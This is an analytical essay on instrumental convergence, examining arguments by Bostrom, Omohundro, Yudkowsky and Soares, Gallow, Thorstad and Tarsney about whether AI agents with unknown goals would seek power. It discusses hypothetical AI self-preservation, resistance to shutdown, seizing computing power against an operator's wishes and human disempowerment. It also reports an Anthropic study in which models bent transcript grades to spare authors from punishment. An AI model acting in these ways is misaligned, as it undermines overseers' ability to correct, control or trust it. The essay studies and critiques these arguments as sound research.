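# Instrumental convergence as a way of predicting agents whose goals are unknown

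## Why anyone would predict an agent without knowing its goals

Instrumental convergence is the tendency of agents with very different aims to seek many of the same means. A hospital and a drug cartel exist for different purposes, yet both want money and reliable staff. Since about 2008, writers on artificial intelligence have applied the idea to machines, above all to superintelligence, a hypothetical machine whose abilities far exceed those of any human. They argue that such a machine would probably try to stay in operation and gain resources, almost regardless of its purpose. The argument is best known as a reason for alarm, but it can also be used for forecasting. If nearly every goal an agent might have gives it a reason to do something, an observer can expect the agent to do it without finding out which goal it has. A forecast that uses no specific information about what the agent ultimately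 wants is a goal-agnostic prediction.

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something an agent wants because it helps to achieve something else. The same goal can be final for one agent and instrumental for another. Most people want to stay alive for its own sake, whereas software might want to keep running only because it cannot otherwise finish its task. In this literature, an agent wants something if it chooses its actions because they tend to bring that thing about, whether or not it has feelings.

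### What intelligence leaves open

We may not be able to infer an agent's goals from its intelligence, so we need a way to predict what it will do without knowing them. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning in general. Because this skill can serve any end, he proposes the orthogonality thesis, that an agent could have almost any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it is. He allows some weak exceptions. A very unintelligent system may lack the memory for very complicated motives, and an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis concerns only what is possible, so it doesn't imply that engineers would find it easy to give a superintelligence any goal they liked.

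Bostrom argues that intelligence and final goals can vary independently, so a highly intelligent agent need not come to want what is worth wanting. David Hume's theory of motivation supports this, since it holds that beliefs alone never move anyone to act without some desire. But Bostrom's thesis does not depend on Hume. Even if some beliefs do motivate by themselves, an agent might have standing desires strong enough to override them, or might be highly intelligent and never acquire those beliefs. Bostrom borrows an example from Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way except when they will fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be an excellent planner. The thesis depends largely on defining intelligence narrowly, as skill at planning, so a critic who thinks true rationality includes caring about the right things can still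 accept it. The narrow definition is useful to a forecaster because planning skill makes a system effective whether or not its aims deserve approval.

If the thesis is right, a machine's intelligence indicates how well it will achieve its goals but not what those goals are, so intelligence alone seems to give a forecaster no basis for predicting what it will do. People rarely face this problem with one another because they can assume that others share common human motives. Bostrom notes that even an alien, if it had evolved, would probably have motives to do with food, injury or offspring. An artificial mind need not care about any of these. Its only final goal might be to count the grains of sand on Boracay or to calculate the decimals of pi forever.

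### Three routes to a prediction

Bostrom thinks the problem is less hopeless than it looks and describes three approaches to it, which differ mainly in what the forecaster has to know.

Prediction through design competence relies on what a system's designers want. If they want it to pursue a certain goal, and can engineer it so that it stably does, then one can predict that it will pursue that goal. The forecaster therefore has to know who the designers are, what they intend, and that they will succeed. The last of these causes trouble. David Thorstad (2026), a critic of the larger argument from convergence to catastrophe, describes a small failure in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. The designers of an artificial agent rewarded it for keeping down the number of tomatoes that were visibly unwatered. Anyone predicting its behavior from the designers' wishes would have expected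 it to water the tomatoes, but it learned to put a bucket over its head and stopped watering.

Prediction through inheritance applies to agents derived from a human. The clearest case is whole brain emulation, a detailed computer simulation of a particular person's brain, which might keep that person's motives even after its abilities were enhanced. The forecaster needs to know what the person wanted and whether the emulation still has those motives. Bostrom urges caution about assuming that it does, because both the copying and any later enhancement could corrupt the motives.

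Language models may also inherit human goals from the enormous quantities of writing they learn from, though more loosely than an emulation would. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) stresses that these texts express a great diversity of human goals and values, and objects to the idea that an intelligent agent serves one overriding goal. The point has some force, since a system trained on human writing is hardly a random draw from all possible minds. Still, the training texts help a forecaster much less than an emulation's single template would, because they express the values of both honest and dishonest people and do not determine which of those values a system will act on.

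Prediction through convergent instrumental reasons requires much less knowledge of the agent's goals. The forecaster considers a wide range of goals the agent might have, works out what would help achieve each of them in the agent's situation, and looks for means that are useful for many of them. Bostrom holds that this can work even for someone who knows virtually nothing about the agent's final goals, and that it works better the more intelligent the agent is. The forecaster still needs to know other things, such as which options the agent has and what they would lead to. The forecast is also less specific than one based on known goals, since it predicts the agent's intermediate aims but not its specific actions.

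Forecasters can't infer a system's final goal from its designers' intentions if the designers may have failed to instill the goal they intended. If the system is not a copy of a human, they can't infer its goal from a human original either. And if the orthogonality thesis is true, the system's intelligence is no guide to its goal. Forecasters can still use convergent reasons, which are the reasons for action that the candidate goals share. Christian Tarsney argues in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) that even someone who knows nothing about an agent's final goals can make some non-trivial predictions about its instrumental goals, provided that the agent is at least minimally rational in choosing means.

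The method may be more than a fallback, however, because it is useful even when the designers succeed. Suppose they wanted a machine that calculates the decimals of pi, and the machine they built has exactly that goal. Someone who knows their intentions can predict that it will calculate. But they need a further step to see that the machine has a reason to acquire more computers, since these would let it calculate more decimals. Bostrom uses cases like this to warn that an agent with a harmless-looking goal may still interfere with human interests.

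### From Omohundro's drives to Bostrom's list

The reasoning predates the term "instrumental convergence". In *The Basic AI Drives*, Stephen Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives". They would model their own workings, improve themselves, make their goals explicit, protect those goals from modification, resist harm, and acquire resources and use them efficiently. His stock example was a chess-playing robot. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk from March 2008, he reasoned that the robot would try to prevent anyone from switching it off, because it can't play chess while off, which is a very poor outcome by its own standards. He expected it would also try to copy itself onto other machines and take resources, even though its only given goal was chess.

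Omohundro described drives as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted", but later retellings often drop the qualification. A forecast based on drives holds only if nobody has effectively counteracted them, so the forecaster needs to know whether the designers tried to and whether they succeeded. Omohundro doubted that crude attempts would work, at least against self-improvement. If the designers barred a system from its own code, it would treat the barrier as another problem to solve. If they gave it a revulsion against changing itself, it might build another agent to carry out the changed computations. These arguments concern hypothetical systems, and the qualification makes them hard to test, because when a machine lacks a drive, one can always suppose that something in its design counteracted it.

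Bostrom objects that the word "drive" suggests a felt urge, which willpower may sometimes resist. He remarks that nobody has a drive to file a tax return, though filing one serves many human purposes because it averts trouble. He therefore speaks of instrumental values. His instrumental convergence thesis is that some of these values are convergent, meaning that for a wide range of final goals and in many situations, "their attainment would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized". From this he infers that they are "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". The thesis is narrower than Omohundro's claim about systems of any design, because it covers a wide range of goals rather than all of them.

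Bostrom proposes five convergent goals:

1. Self-preservation: an agent that is still around in the future can usually do something then to advance its goal.
2. Goal-content integrity: an agent is more likely to serve its present final goals later if it still has them, and so it has a reason to prevent changes to them.
3. Cognitive enhancement: better reasoning tends to improve an agent's decisions, and so does better information.
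4. Technological perfection: more efficient technology yields more of what the agent values from the same inputs.
5. Resource acquisition: matter, energy and computing power are of use in almost any project.

Although survival comes before goal-content integrity in the list, Bostrom regards goal-content integrity as in a sense more fundamental for software. A program that can copy itself exactly loses little when one copy disappears, as long as the others keep pursuing the same goal. But goal-content integrity has exceptions. An agent might adopt keeping promises as a new final goal, and let others verify this, because they would otherwise refuse to deal with it.

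Even an agent with a modest goal can have a reason to acquire resources. Bostrom imagines an agent whose goal is to make just 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that each meets the specification. Each check is worth less than the one before, but the agent still has a reason to continue if it has nothing better to do and gives up nothing by using the resources.

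### Expected utility and the assumptions about the agent

Most of these arguments turn on chances, and the usual tool for handling chances is expected utility. A utility is a number for how much an agent values an outcome. The expected utility of an option is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. With two possible outcomes the formula is

EU = p × U(first outcome) + (1 − p) × U(second outcome),

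where p is the probability of the first outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates the idea with a walker who wonders whether to take an umbrella. The probability of rain is 0.6. If she leaves the umbrella at home she will end up either wet, which has utility 0, or dry and unencumbered, which has utility 10. The expected utility of leaving it is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. Taking it guarantees that she stays dry but encumbered, with utility 5, and so she should take it.

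If the walker's utilities were instead 2 for wet, 8 for dry and unencumbered, and 4 for dry but encumbered, she would rank the outcomes exactly as before. But leaving the umbrella would now have an expected utility of 4.4, against 4 for taking it, so an observer who knew only the order of her preferences could not tell which she would choose. Predicting an agent without knowing its goals is possible only where the same option has the higher expected utility under a great many different assignments of utility.

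Even without knowing an agent's goal, we can probably predict that it will prefer not to be switched off. Suppose an agent has a task to complete by tomorrow, with utility 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. The chance of success is 0.7 if the agent keeps running and 0.1 if someone switches it off, and running has no downside for the agent. Its expected utility is then 0.7 if it keeps running and 0.1 if it is switched off. The agent would have the same reason to keep running whether the task were a chess match or a proof, so long as its own work raises the chance of success. An agent whose only goal is to be off would have the opposite preference, which is why the thesis is limited to a wide range of goals rather than all of them.

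Omohundro argues that an AI system would maximize expected utility because anything else leaves it open to exploitation, and a self-improving system would want to remove such flaws. For example, an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles and waste its resources. Riley Harris, in a summary of the philosopher Adam Bales's paper *Will AI avoid exploitation?*, separates three claims that a forecaster would need: that AI will avoid exploitation, that avoiding it means maximizing expected utility, and that we can predict agents who do maximize it. Bales rejects all three. Bostrom similarly concedes that incoherent beliefs do little harm to an agent that never meets anyone clever enough to bet against them. Tarsney is also skeptical of the exploitation argument, but keeps expected utility maximization as a substantive assumption about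 what it is to choose means rationally. This seems the safest approach. As Tarsney points out, it requires no assumption about the content of final goals, since maximizing expected utility is compatible with any ranking of outcomes.

The method assumes that the agent has goals about the future and that it chooses means well. An agent that cared only about the present moment would have no instrumental reason to survive into the next one, so Bostrom's case for self-preservation begins with a goal that extends some way ahead. Competence in choosing means connects the two halves of his thesis, which Thorstad calls Goal Realization (certain things would help with a wide range of goals) and Goal Pursuit (a wide range of agents are likely to seek those things). If agents failed to notice what would help them, or noticed but did not act, Goal Realization could be true and Goal Pursuit false. Thorstad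 adds that it may not be obvious that AI systems are well modeled as having goals and optimizing for them. Tarsney grants that a very capable system might not have to be an agent in this sense, but he expects developers to build increasingly agentic systems anyway, because a system that carries out complex plans on its own can substitute for human labor.

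## Stating what is being predicted

A forecaster must decide which facts about an agent's future to predict, even when the agent has goals and chooses its means well. A forecast can concern an exact action, such as the next message a machine will send; a kind of means, such as gaining computing power by one route or another; or an end result, such as whether the machine will have finished its task by Friday. The common objection that a superintelligence would be inherently unpredictable does not distinguish between these kinds of forecast.

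### Moves, outcomes and kinds of means

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) answers that objection with an example from chess. A weak player faces a program that plays far better than she does. She can't reliably predict its moves, because if she could, she could play them herself and would be as good as the program. But she can predict with great confidence that she will lose.

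A weak chess player can be sure that she will lose to a strong program without knowing which moves it will make, even though the moves determine the result. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares discuss this puzzle in *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They explain that the rules of chess fix a vast structure of possible games, and that a stronger player knows more truths about this structure. Suppose the weak player listed the move she thought the program was most likely to make in every position. A program that followed her list would play about as well as she does, and she might well beat it. Her confidence that she will lose therefore comes from evidence that the program is stronger, such as its record against people like her, and not from her guesses about its moves.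 When it plays a move that looks to her like a blunder, she should suspect that she has missed something.

If we know an agent's goals, then as we become more confident that it is very intelligent, we become less confident about its exact moves but more confident that it will bring about the outcome it aims at. The exception is a domain where we know the best strategy ourselves, as most adults do in tic-tac-toe. Yudkowsky describes this pattern in *Instrumental convergence*, a reference article on the discussion site GreaterWrong, and calls it Vingean uncertainty, after the novelist Vernor Vinge.

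The weak player also knows what the program is trying to do. If its goal might be to win, to lose quickly or to keep its bishops for as long as possible, she could infer very little about the result from its great skill. A forecaster who doesn't know an agent's goals has the same problem. The forecaster can't predict the agent's exact actions, because of its intelligence, or the end result, because its goals are unknown. The forecaster can only try to predict the kinds of means the agent will use.

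On GreaterWrong, Yudkowsky presents convergence as a caveat to Vingean uncertainty, because we may be able to predict that some of an agent's intermediate steps will fall into broad categories even if we don't know its exact actions or final goal. He imagines landing on a distant planet and finding giant metal pipes and superconducting cables. A visitor could tell that someone had built them for a purpose without knowing what it was, because efficient ways of moving energy and materials suit a great many purposes. Anyone who makes diamonds or paperclips in bulk needs energy, and the best way to deliver it probably varies little between the two, even though the products have almost nothing in common.

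He makes the claim a little more exact by calling a class of strategies convergent if, given what we believe about the world, at least 90% of utility functions seem to have their best findable strategy in that class. In his simplest case, a highly capable player must choose at the very start between gathering more resources later and never gathering any more. We could guess the player's choice without being able to guess how the gathering would go. The 90% is an intuitive estimate, and it has no definite meaning until someone says how to count utility functions.

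Bostrom attaches a similar warning to his own thesis, that an agent's behavior may not be easy to predict even if it has convergent reasons and recognizes them. A superintelligence could devise plans that wouldn't readily occur to us, and might even exploit undiscovered physical phenomena. Predictions are therefore less reliable the more narrowly they specify the means. We can fairly safely guess that an agent will acquire resources, but much less safely that it will mine them with pickaxes, an example from GreaterWrong, since it may well find a better method.

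The agent does not need to want a convergent means for its own sake, so it will drop that means whenever something else works better. In Yudkowsky's example, a strong chess program tends to protect its pawns because losing them usually lowers its chance of checkmate, but it will sacrifice one when doing so raises that chance. We can therefore predict that the program will usually protect its pawns, but not that it always will.

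### Four claims of rising strength

Suppose that the means in question is computing power. A forecaster might make any of four claims about it, each harder to establish than the one before:

1. Having more computing power would help the agent achieve its goals.
2. The agent has some reason to seek more computing power.
3. The agent will seek it.
4. The agent will seek it to a degree that, if it succeeded, would disempower humanity.

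Bostrom infers what agents are likely to pursue from what would help them. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow rejects this inference in *Instrumental Divergence*. He separates the claim that power, technology and resources would be valuable for a superintelligent agent to have from the claim that it would be rational for the agent to pursue them. Thorstad distinguishes Goal Realization and Goal Pursuit from a third claim, Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, which is that a wide range of agents would be likely to pursue certain things to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded.

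The claim that something would be useful to have is often trivial. Gallow points out that if "power" means the ability to pursue one's ends effectively and without cost, then power is valuable to everyone by definition. Birthday candles would be valuable in the same sense if they cost nothing, but we shouldn't conclude that superintelligent machines will use them.

An agent may also have no reason to seek something that would help it. A chess program would win more often if its opponents played drunk, but it has no reason to try to get them drunk if none of its available actions affects how much they drink.

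An agent that can act to get something useful has some reason to try, but it may not notice that reason. In the GreaterWrong article, Yudkowsky says a program won't automatically see more computing power as useful unless it understands that it is a program and that it achieves more with more hardware. Training could lead to similar behavior without this understanding if the program did better whenever its programmers added hardware and training then reinforced the related behavior.

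The agent may also have a better way to reach its goal. In Yudkowsky's example, you want to get to San Francisco and he offers you a plane ticket for $20,000. Buying it beats doing nothing, but someone else is selling a ticket for $400. To show that agents will use a certain means, a forecaster must therefore compare it with the best alternative. But many informal arguments for convergence only compare having a thing with not having it.

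Gallow uses himself as an example. Being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but he isn't at all likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the wealth, and he might well fail. He thinks writers blur this difference when they say that an agent "will be incentivised" to get something. The phrase can mean that the agent would benefit from getting it, which is easier to show, or that it would be rational for the agent to try, which is what a forecaster needs to show.

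Thorstad has no doubt that money would serve many of his goals, but he says it doesn't follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He does pursue money in a modest way, since he hopes to receive his salary every month. Far fewer people pursue it in ways that seriously harm others, and hardly anyone seeks total and permanent control over humanity, partly because most people find the prospect unappealing. Records of a million people collecting their salaries would be almost no evidence that people would seize the treasury, even though they would be excellent evidence that people seek money.

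An artificial agent may lack the scruples that hold Thorstad back, but a forecaster who knows nothing about the agent's goals isn't entitled to assume that it lacks them. If the forecaster argues that most agents will lack concern for people because few possible goals include it, the forecast depends on a way of counting goals, and Thorstad has separate objections to that. He also describes two ways in which an agent's concern for people could be too weak to restrain it. The agent might attach much too little disvalue to human disempowerment, which he calls catastrophic underweighting. Or it might value some other goal so strongly that achieving it would outweigh that disvalue, which he calls rapid swamping. Establishing Catastrophic Goal Pursuit requires evidence that a wide range of agents will have goals like these, and evidence that agents find power useful doesn't show that they will.

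An agent can't seek a catastrophic amount of power without seeking power, so catastrophic power-seeking can't be more probable than power-seeking in general. Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 0.8 that an agent will seek more computing power, and a probability of 0.1 that, if it does, it will seek a catastrophic amount of it. The probability that the agent will seek a catastrophic amount is then 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. If the forecaster became certain that the agent would seek more computing power, this would rise only to 0.1. For a catastrophe to happen, the agent would also have to succeed, which depends on its abilities and on who opposes it.

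### Easy calls and hard calls

Yudkowsky and Soares think we can be confident even of the catastrophe. Their book begins by contrasting hard calls with easy ones, in a passage that Lincoln Quirk quotes in his review, *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?* Anybody can predict that you won't win the lottery tomorrow, though nobody can say which numbers you will pick or which will come up. An ice cube dropped into hot water will melt, though nobody can calculate where each of its molecules will be ten minutes later. In both cases almost every path leads to the same outcome, so we don't need to know which path events will take. On this view, forecasting successfully is largely a matter of finding questions with this structure.

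Yudkowsky and Soares believe that convergence makes it possible to answer some questions about a superintelligence without knowing its goals. In the supplement's *Instrumental Convergence*, they compare agents to drivers, who have many destinations but almost all need to stop for fuel sometimes. They expect a superintelligence to care about many strange things, perhaps millions, none of which it could best achieve by leaving people happy, alive and free. If even one of these preferences can always be satisfied further, the agent has a use for every additional resource, and would rather not share the universe with other superintelligences. Humans would threaten it because they might build another one at a time it doesn't control. It would also want to survive, and it would prefer reliable plans, which tend to be fast and to leave few decisions to anyone else. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude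 that the likely outcome is dire for humans, and that this conclusion depends relatively little on what the strange preferences are.

An argument on GreaterWrong strengthens their case by removing the need to guess the agent's plan. Suppose a superintelligence with no initial opposition could make an enormous number N of paperclips by spreading as far as possible and converting all the matter it could reach. If it wants as many paperclips as possible and is good at getting them, we should expect it to make at least N, whatever method it uses. Someone who expects it to trade with humans and respect their property has to explain how that would yield more than N paperclips, not just more than doing nothing would. The reasoning is sound for an agent with an open-ended goal, no opposition and no concern for people, but a forecaster who doesn't know the agent's goals can't assume that they are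 open-ended or that the agent has no concern for people.

Quirk calls the contrast between hard and easy calls a great starting point, but he objects that the comparison with physics implies a confidence close to that of natural law. He searched the book for the phrase "easy call" and found that it covered both the prediction that Stockfish, a leading chess program, will beat you and the prediction that superhuman AI will cause humanity's extinction. Another easy call, that Vesna Vulović would die in a 1972 plane crash, turned out to be wrong, and Yudkowsky and Soares themselves offer her survival as a ray of hope. Quirk agrees that a superintelligence could defeat humanity, but is less persuaded that it would certainly decide to. He thinks this hardly matters for policy, since he would oppose building such a machine whether the probability of catastrophe were 10%, 50% or 90%. It does matter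 for forecasting, because at 10% a forecaster would predict that the catastrophe won't happen.

Quirk's objection to the physics comparison seems right. We are sure about the lottery because we know the odds, and about the ice because people have watched ice melt many times. We have no comparable odds for the goals of a superintelligence, and no record of earlier superintelligences. Yudkowsky is more careful in his GreaterWrong article than in the book, and says that a claim about convergence describes the whole range of possible agents and doesn't predict what will happen in any particular laboratory. We can't infer from it alone how likely developers are to want an agent that doesn't seek resources, to try to build one, and to succeed.

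Changing Lanes' *Book Review* raises a more basic objection, that the book never establishes that a capable AI must come to want things at all. The reviewer later added a note about contrary evidence from a report by the AI developer Anthropic. Models graded transcripts under instructions stating that a negative grade would lead to punishment for the transcript's author. They gave positive grades about 74% of the time, but only 3% of the time when the instructions attached the punishment to positive grades instead. The grades evidently depended on their consequences, as one would expect of a system with aims. But sparing an author from punishment is a very different aim from gaining power, so the result bears on whether AI systems have goals and hardly at all on whether they will pursue convergent ones.

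### The form of a checkable forecast

Forecasts based on instrumental convergence can be tested only if events could contradict them. "Advanced AI will tend to seek power" is hard to test because it has no date and almost anything might count as power. A testable forecast lists the agent's options, sets a time limit and gives each option a probability. It also needs a baseline to show how much it improves on a blind guess.

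Gallow provides a suitable baseline. When an agent must choose one of n acts and we know almost nothing about its desires, he calls an act weakly convergent if the probability that the agent chooses it is above 1/n. With five options, an act with a probability of 0.25 passes this test, even though the agent will probably do something else. In ordinary speech, "likely to seek power" means a probability above one half, which exceeds the baseline by more as the number of options grows.

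The baseline depends on how the forecaster divides up the options. Yudkowsky's choice between gathering more resources and never gathering any has a baseline of 1/2. But an agent could gather resources by asking its operator for another server or by seizing a power station, so even if we correctly forecast that it would gather them, we would have very little idea what to expect. A forecaster could also lower the baseline for one option just by splitting another in two. It is best to fix the list of options before giving probabilities.

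A single agent's choice can't show whether a probability of 0.6 was right, so the forecast should cover many similar cases. A common way to mark such forecasts is the Brier score. For each case, subtract the forecast probability from 1 if the agent chose the option, or from 0 if it didn't, and square the result. The score is the average of these squares, and lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster gives one of three options a probability of 0.6, and 60 out of 100 agents choose it. The score is

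0.6 × (1 − 0.6)² + 0.4 × (0 − 0.6)² = 0.24.

Someone who had simply used the baseline of 1/3 would have scored about 0.31, so the forecaster did know something.

Nobody can yet check a forecast about superintelligence in this way. But someone who understands why a distant event will happen can usually predict something about the time before it. A hydrologist who expects a river to flood a town on Friday can say roughly how high the water will be upstream on Wednesday. Similarly, a forecaster who expects superintelligent machines to resist shutdown should be able to say what less capable machines will do before then, or explain why their behavior will give no sign of what is coming.

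Consider an agent that runs on a fixed allotment of computers and whose goals we don't know. Its operator offers to switch it off, but is equally willing to let it go on working within the allotment. The operator has forbidden it to take any more computing power. By midnight the agent must do one of three things:

- Stop: it accepts the offer and lets the operator switch it off.
- Continue: it keeps running within its limits.
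- Expand: it tries to gain more computing power against the operator's wishes.

The baseline for each option is 1/3. A forecaster with no specific information about the agent's goals might give Expand a probability of 0.5, Continue 0.4 and Stop 0.1. By midnight, we could check this forecast against what the agent had done. An attempt to expand would count even if it failed, because the forecast is about what the agent seeks. But trying to expand is much less extreme than trying to disempower humanity, so a correct forecast of Expand would do little to support the catastrophic claim.

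An agent that wants to stay in operation can either Continue or Expand. The forecast that it won't Stop therefore covers two of the three options and has a baseline of 2/3, so a forecaster who gave it a probability of 0.7 would barely exceed the baseline. An argument for self-preservation doesn't favor Expand over Continue, because both keep the agent in operation. To predict Expand, the forecaster would have to show that trying to take more computing power serves most of the agent's possible goals better than carrying on with what it has.

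## Finding which options can be ranked without knowing the goals

A forecaster who doesn't know what an agent wants can still compare its options by what each would let it bring about. Someone with a car can reach every place she could reach on foot, and many others. If we ignore the car's costs, having it can't leave her worse off, wherever she wants to go. Tarsney builds a mathematical framework on this idea and uses it to prove that agents with unknown goals tend to choose power, in several precise senses of the word. He also proves that no definition of power lets a forecaster rank every pair of options.

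### Decision trees and lotteries

Tarsney represents an agent's situation as a decision tree. At a choice node the agent decides which branch to follow, and at a chance node each branch has a fixed probability. Every path ends in an outcome. The tree has finitely many nodes, and the number of possible outcomes is finite but at least three.

Suppose a machine can influence a lamp that will end the night red, green or blue, and its goal depends only on the final color. If the machine leaves the lamp alone, each color has a probability of 1/3. If it presses a button, the probability of red rises to 1/2 and the others fall to 1/4 each. Each plan gives the machine a lottery, a probability distribution over final outcomes. The machine could also toss a coin to decide whether to press the button, which would give it a lottery halfway between the two.

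We can therefore describe any position in a tree by the set of lotteries the agent could obtain from it. An agent that maximizes expected utility judges a position by the lottery in that set with the highest expected utility. Its final goals are its utilities for the outcomes, and its instrumental goals appear as preferences between positions. For example, it might want to reach the button only because of the colors it could then produce.

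Tarsney's results apply to any finite tree and any ranking of outcomes. Earlier theorems about power-seeking assumed much more about the agent's environment. Benson-Tilsen and Soares, for instance, divided it into regions and specified how resources used at one step produce resources at the next.

### The random agent

To make "most goals" precise, Tarsney imagines drawing an agent's utilities at random, with a number between 0 and 1 for each outcome. He doesn't pick a particular probability distribution to draw them from, but he requires it to meet three conditions:

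- Symmetric: any assignment of utilities is exactly as likely as one that swaps the same numbers among the outcomes. An agent that gives red 0.9, green 0.5 and blue 0 must be as likely as one that gives blue 0.9, red 0.5 and green 0. A swap of this kind is a permutation.
- Regular: we can't rule out any goals in advance. If we picture each assignment of utilities to the three colors as a point in a cube, every region of the cube that has some volume must have some probability.
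- Almost surely non-uniform: there is zero probability that the agent values all outcomes equally, since a system like that has in effect no goals.

A random agent is an expected utility maximizer whose utilities come from such a distribution, and which chooses at random between options it values equally. The agent is certain that its utilities won't change and that it will go on maximizing expected utility. The three conditions are meant to capture only ignorance of the agent's goals. They don't require the utilities of different outcomes to be independent, and they allow most agents to be very easy or very hard to please.

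Tarsney then defines three degrees of convergence for a choice between two positions. A way of ranking positions is weakly convergent if a random agent is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked position as the other one. It is strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to choose the higher-ranked position, and absolutely convergent if the agent does so with probability 1. Each of these must hold for every distribution that meets the three conditions. Weak convergence here is easier to satisfy than Gallow's test of the same name, because an even chance between two options is enough. Even strict convergence may mean only a slight tendency, since a probability of 0.501 would satisfy it.

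### Four kinds of power

In this framework, an agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of lotteries. Tarsney offers four definitions of "wider", which differ in how much they let a forecaster predict.

| Kind of power | What the more powerful position offers | Degree of convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Every lottery the other position offers, and more | Strict |
| Interiority | Every lottery the other position offers, with room to shift the probabilities in every direction | Absolute |
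| Permuted inclusion | Every lottery the other position offers after some relabelling of outcomes, and more | Weak |
| Permuted interiority | Every lottery the other position offers after some relabelling, with room to shift in every direction | Strict |

As an example of inclusion, suppose one room has a switch that turns the lamp red, and another has a switch that turns it either red or green. Assume that ties between colors have zero probability. Half of all random agents prefer green to red, so they go to the room with both colors. The other half can get red in either room, so they are indifferent and go to the room with both colors half the time. The probability of choosing that room is therefore 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4. The general proof has the same structure. If a lottery is available only in the more powerful position, some utility function ranks it above everything the other position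 offers. Slightly different utility functions do too, and regularity gives this cluster of functions positive probability. No utility function can favor the less powerful position, because every lottery available there is also available in the more powerful one.

With interiority, an agent that likes some outcomes more than others always prefers the more powerful position. Suppose that in one room the agent can't control the lamp, and each of three colors has a probability of 1/3. In a second room, the agent can pick any color and give it a probability of 1/2, leaving 1/4 for each of the others. By moving to the second room, the agent gains a quarter of the difference between its utility for its favorite color and its average utility for the three colors. This gain is positive unless the agent likes all three colors equally. More generally, an agent that can shift a little probability in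 any direction can shift it from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more.

Real options are seldom related in either of these ways, because most choices give up some possibilities to gain others. Suppose one room offers only red, and another offers a choice of green or blue. Neither room's set of lotteries contains the other's. But if we relabel red as green, the red room's set becomes part of the other room's set, so the green-or-blue room has more power by permuted inclusion. An agent will choose the red room only if red is its favorite color, which has a probability of 1/3 if there are no ties.

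An option with more power by permuted inclusion is not always more likely to be chosen. Tarsney gives an example, which we restate with the lamp. If the agent goes up, the probabilities of red, green and blue are (1/2, 1/3, 1/6). If it goes down, it can have either (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) or (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Swapping red with green turns the upper lottery into the first of the lower ones, so going down gives more power by permuted inclusion. But blue has the same probability in all three lotteries, so an agent that prefers red to green goes up and one that prefers green to red goes down. The extra lottery is useful only to agents that would have gone down anyway. A random agent is equally likely to go either way, so permuted inclusion is only weakly convergent.

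Permuted interiority restores strict convergence. Suppose one room gives fixed probabilities of 50% for red and 25% for each of the others. A second, adjustable room starts with 50% for green and 25% for each of the others, but lets the agent move 10 percentage points from any color to any other. Without this control, the two rooms would be equally popular by symmetry. With it, agents that only slightly prefer red to green switch to the adjustable room. For example, an agent with utilities of 1 for red, 0.9 for green and 0 for blue values the fixed room at 0.725 and the adjustable room at 0.8. But an agent with utilities of 1 for red, 0.5 for blue and 0 for green still chooses the fixed room, so convergence is strict but not absolute.

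Gallow complains that power is trivially worth having when getting it requires no sacrifice. Tarsney replies that Gallow is criticizing power defined relative to an agent's own ends, whereas Tarsney's four definitions don't mention those ends. A forecaster can therefore say which position is more powerful without knowing what the agent wants. The results also cover power that carries some risk, because if one position has more power than another by interiority, every agent with non-uniform goals will accept at least some small risk of a bad outcome to get it.

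### Survival and free information

Survival is a special case of inclusion. Once an agent is destroyed, it can't affect anything, so only one lottery remains. If it survives, it can get that same lottery by doing nothing, and usually many others by acting. Tarsney notes that this is slightly idealized, since it assumes that an idle agent leaves the world just as a destroyed one would. Survival typically gives more power by interiority as well. An exception is when some outcome has no chance of happening once the agent is destroyed, because the agent couldn't make that outcome any less likely by surviving.

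Surviving is different from having more choices later. Gallow points out that an agent that keeps playing Russian roulette gets a new choice after every round it survives, while one that opts for safety at once may get none. Tarsney's argument compares living with dying, and doesn't imply that an agent will avoid every risk of death. Tarsney is more tentative about resources. Money, energy or computing power would give an agent more power by interiority if they helped it achieve any end whatever, but he admits that this assumption is quite idealized.

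Free information is another special case. In 1967, the statistician I. J. Good proved that an expected utility maximizer never has reason to ignore free evidence. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) describes two forerunners of the proof, an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Janina Hosiasson.

Ahmed and Salow illustrate the theorem in *Don't Look Now* with a bet on a racehorse called Red Rum. You win $1 if the horse wins and lose $1 if it doesn't, and you may listen to a tipster before deciding whether to bet. Suppose the tipster is equally likely to forecast a win or a loss. You think the horse has a 0.8 chance of winning if he forecasts a win, and a 0.3 chance if he forecasts a loss. Without the tip, you think it has a 0.55 chance, so betting is worth $0.10 on average. With the tip, you bet only if he forecasts a win, which is worth 0.5 × $0.60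 + 0.5 × $0 = $0.30 on average.

Good's proof generalizes this comparison. For each possible finding e and act a,

average over e of [best EU(a given e)] ≥ best over a of [average EU(a given e)].

On the left the agent chooses the best act for each finding separately, while on the right it must choose one act for all of them. It can't lose by choosing separately, because it can choose the same act every time. Tarsney's version of the argument likewise relies on the fact that an agent that acquires free information keeps every lottery it had before, since it can act as though it had learned nothing.

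### When an agent prefers not to know

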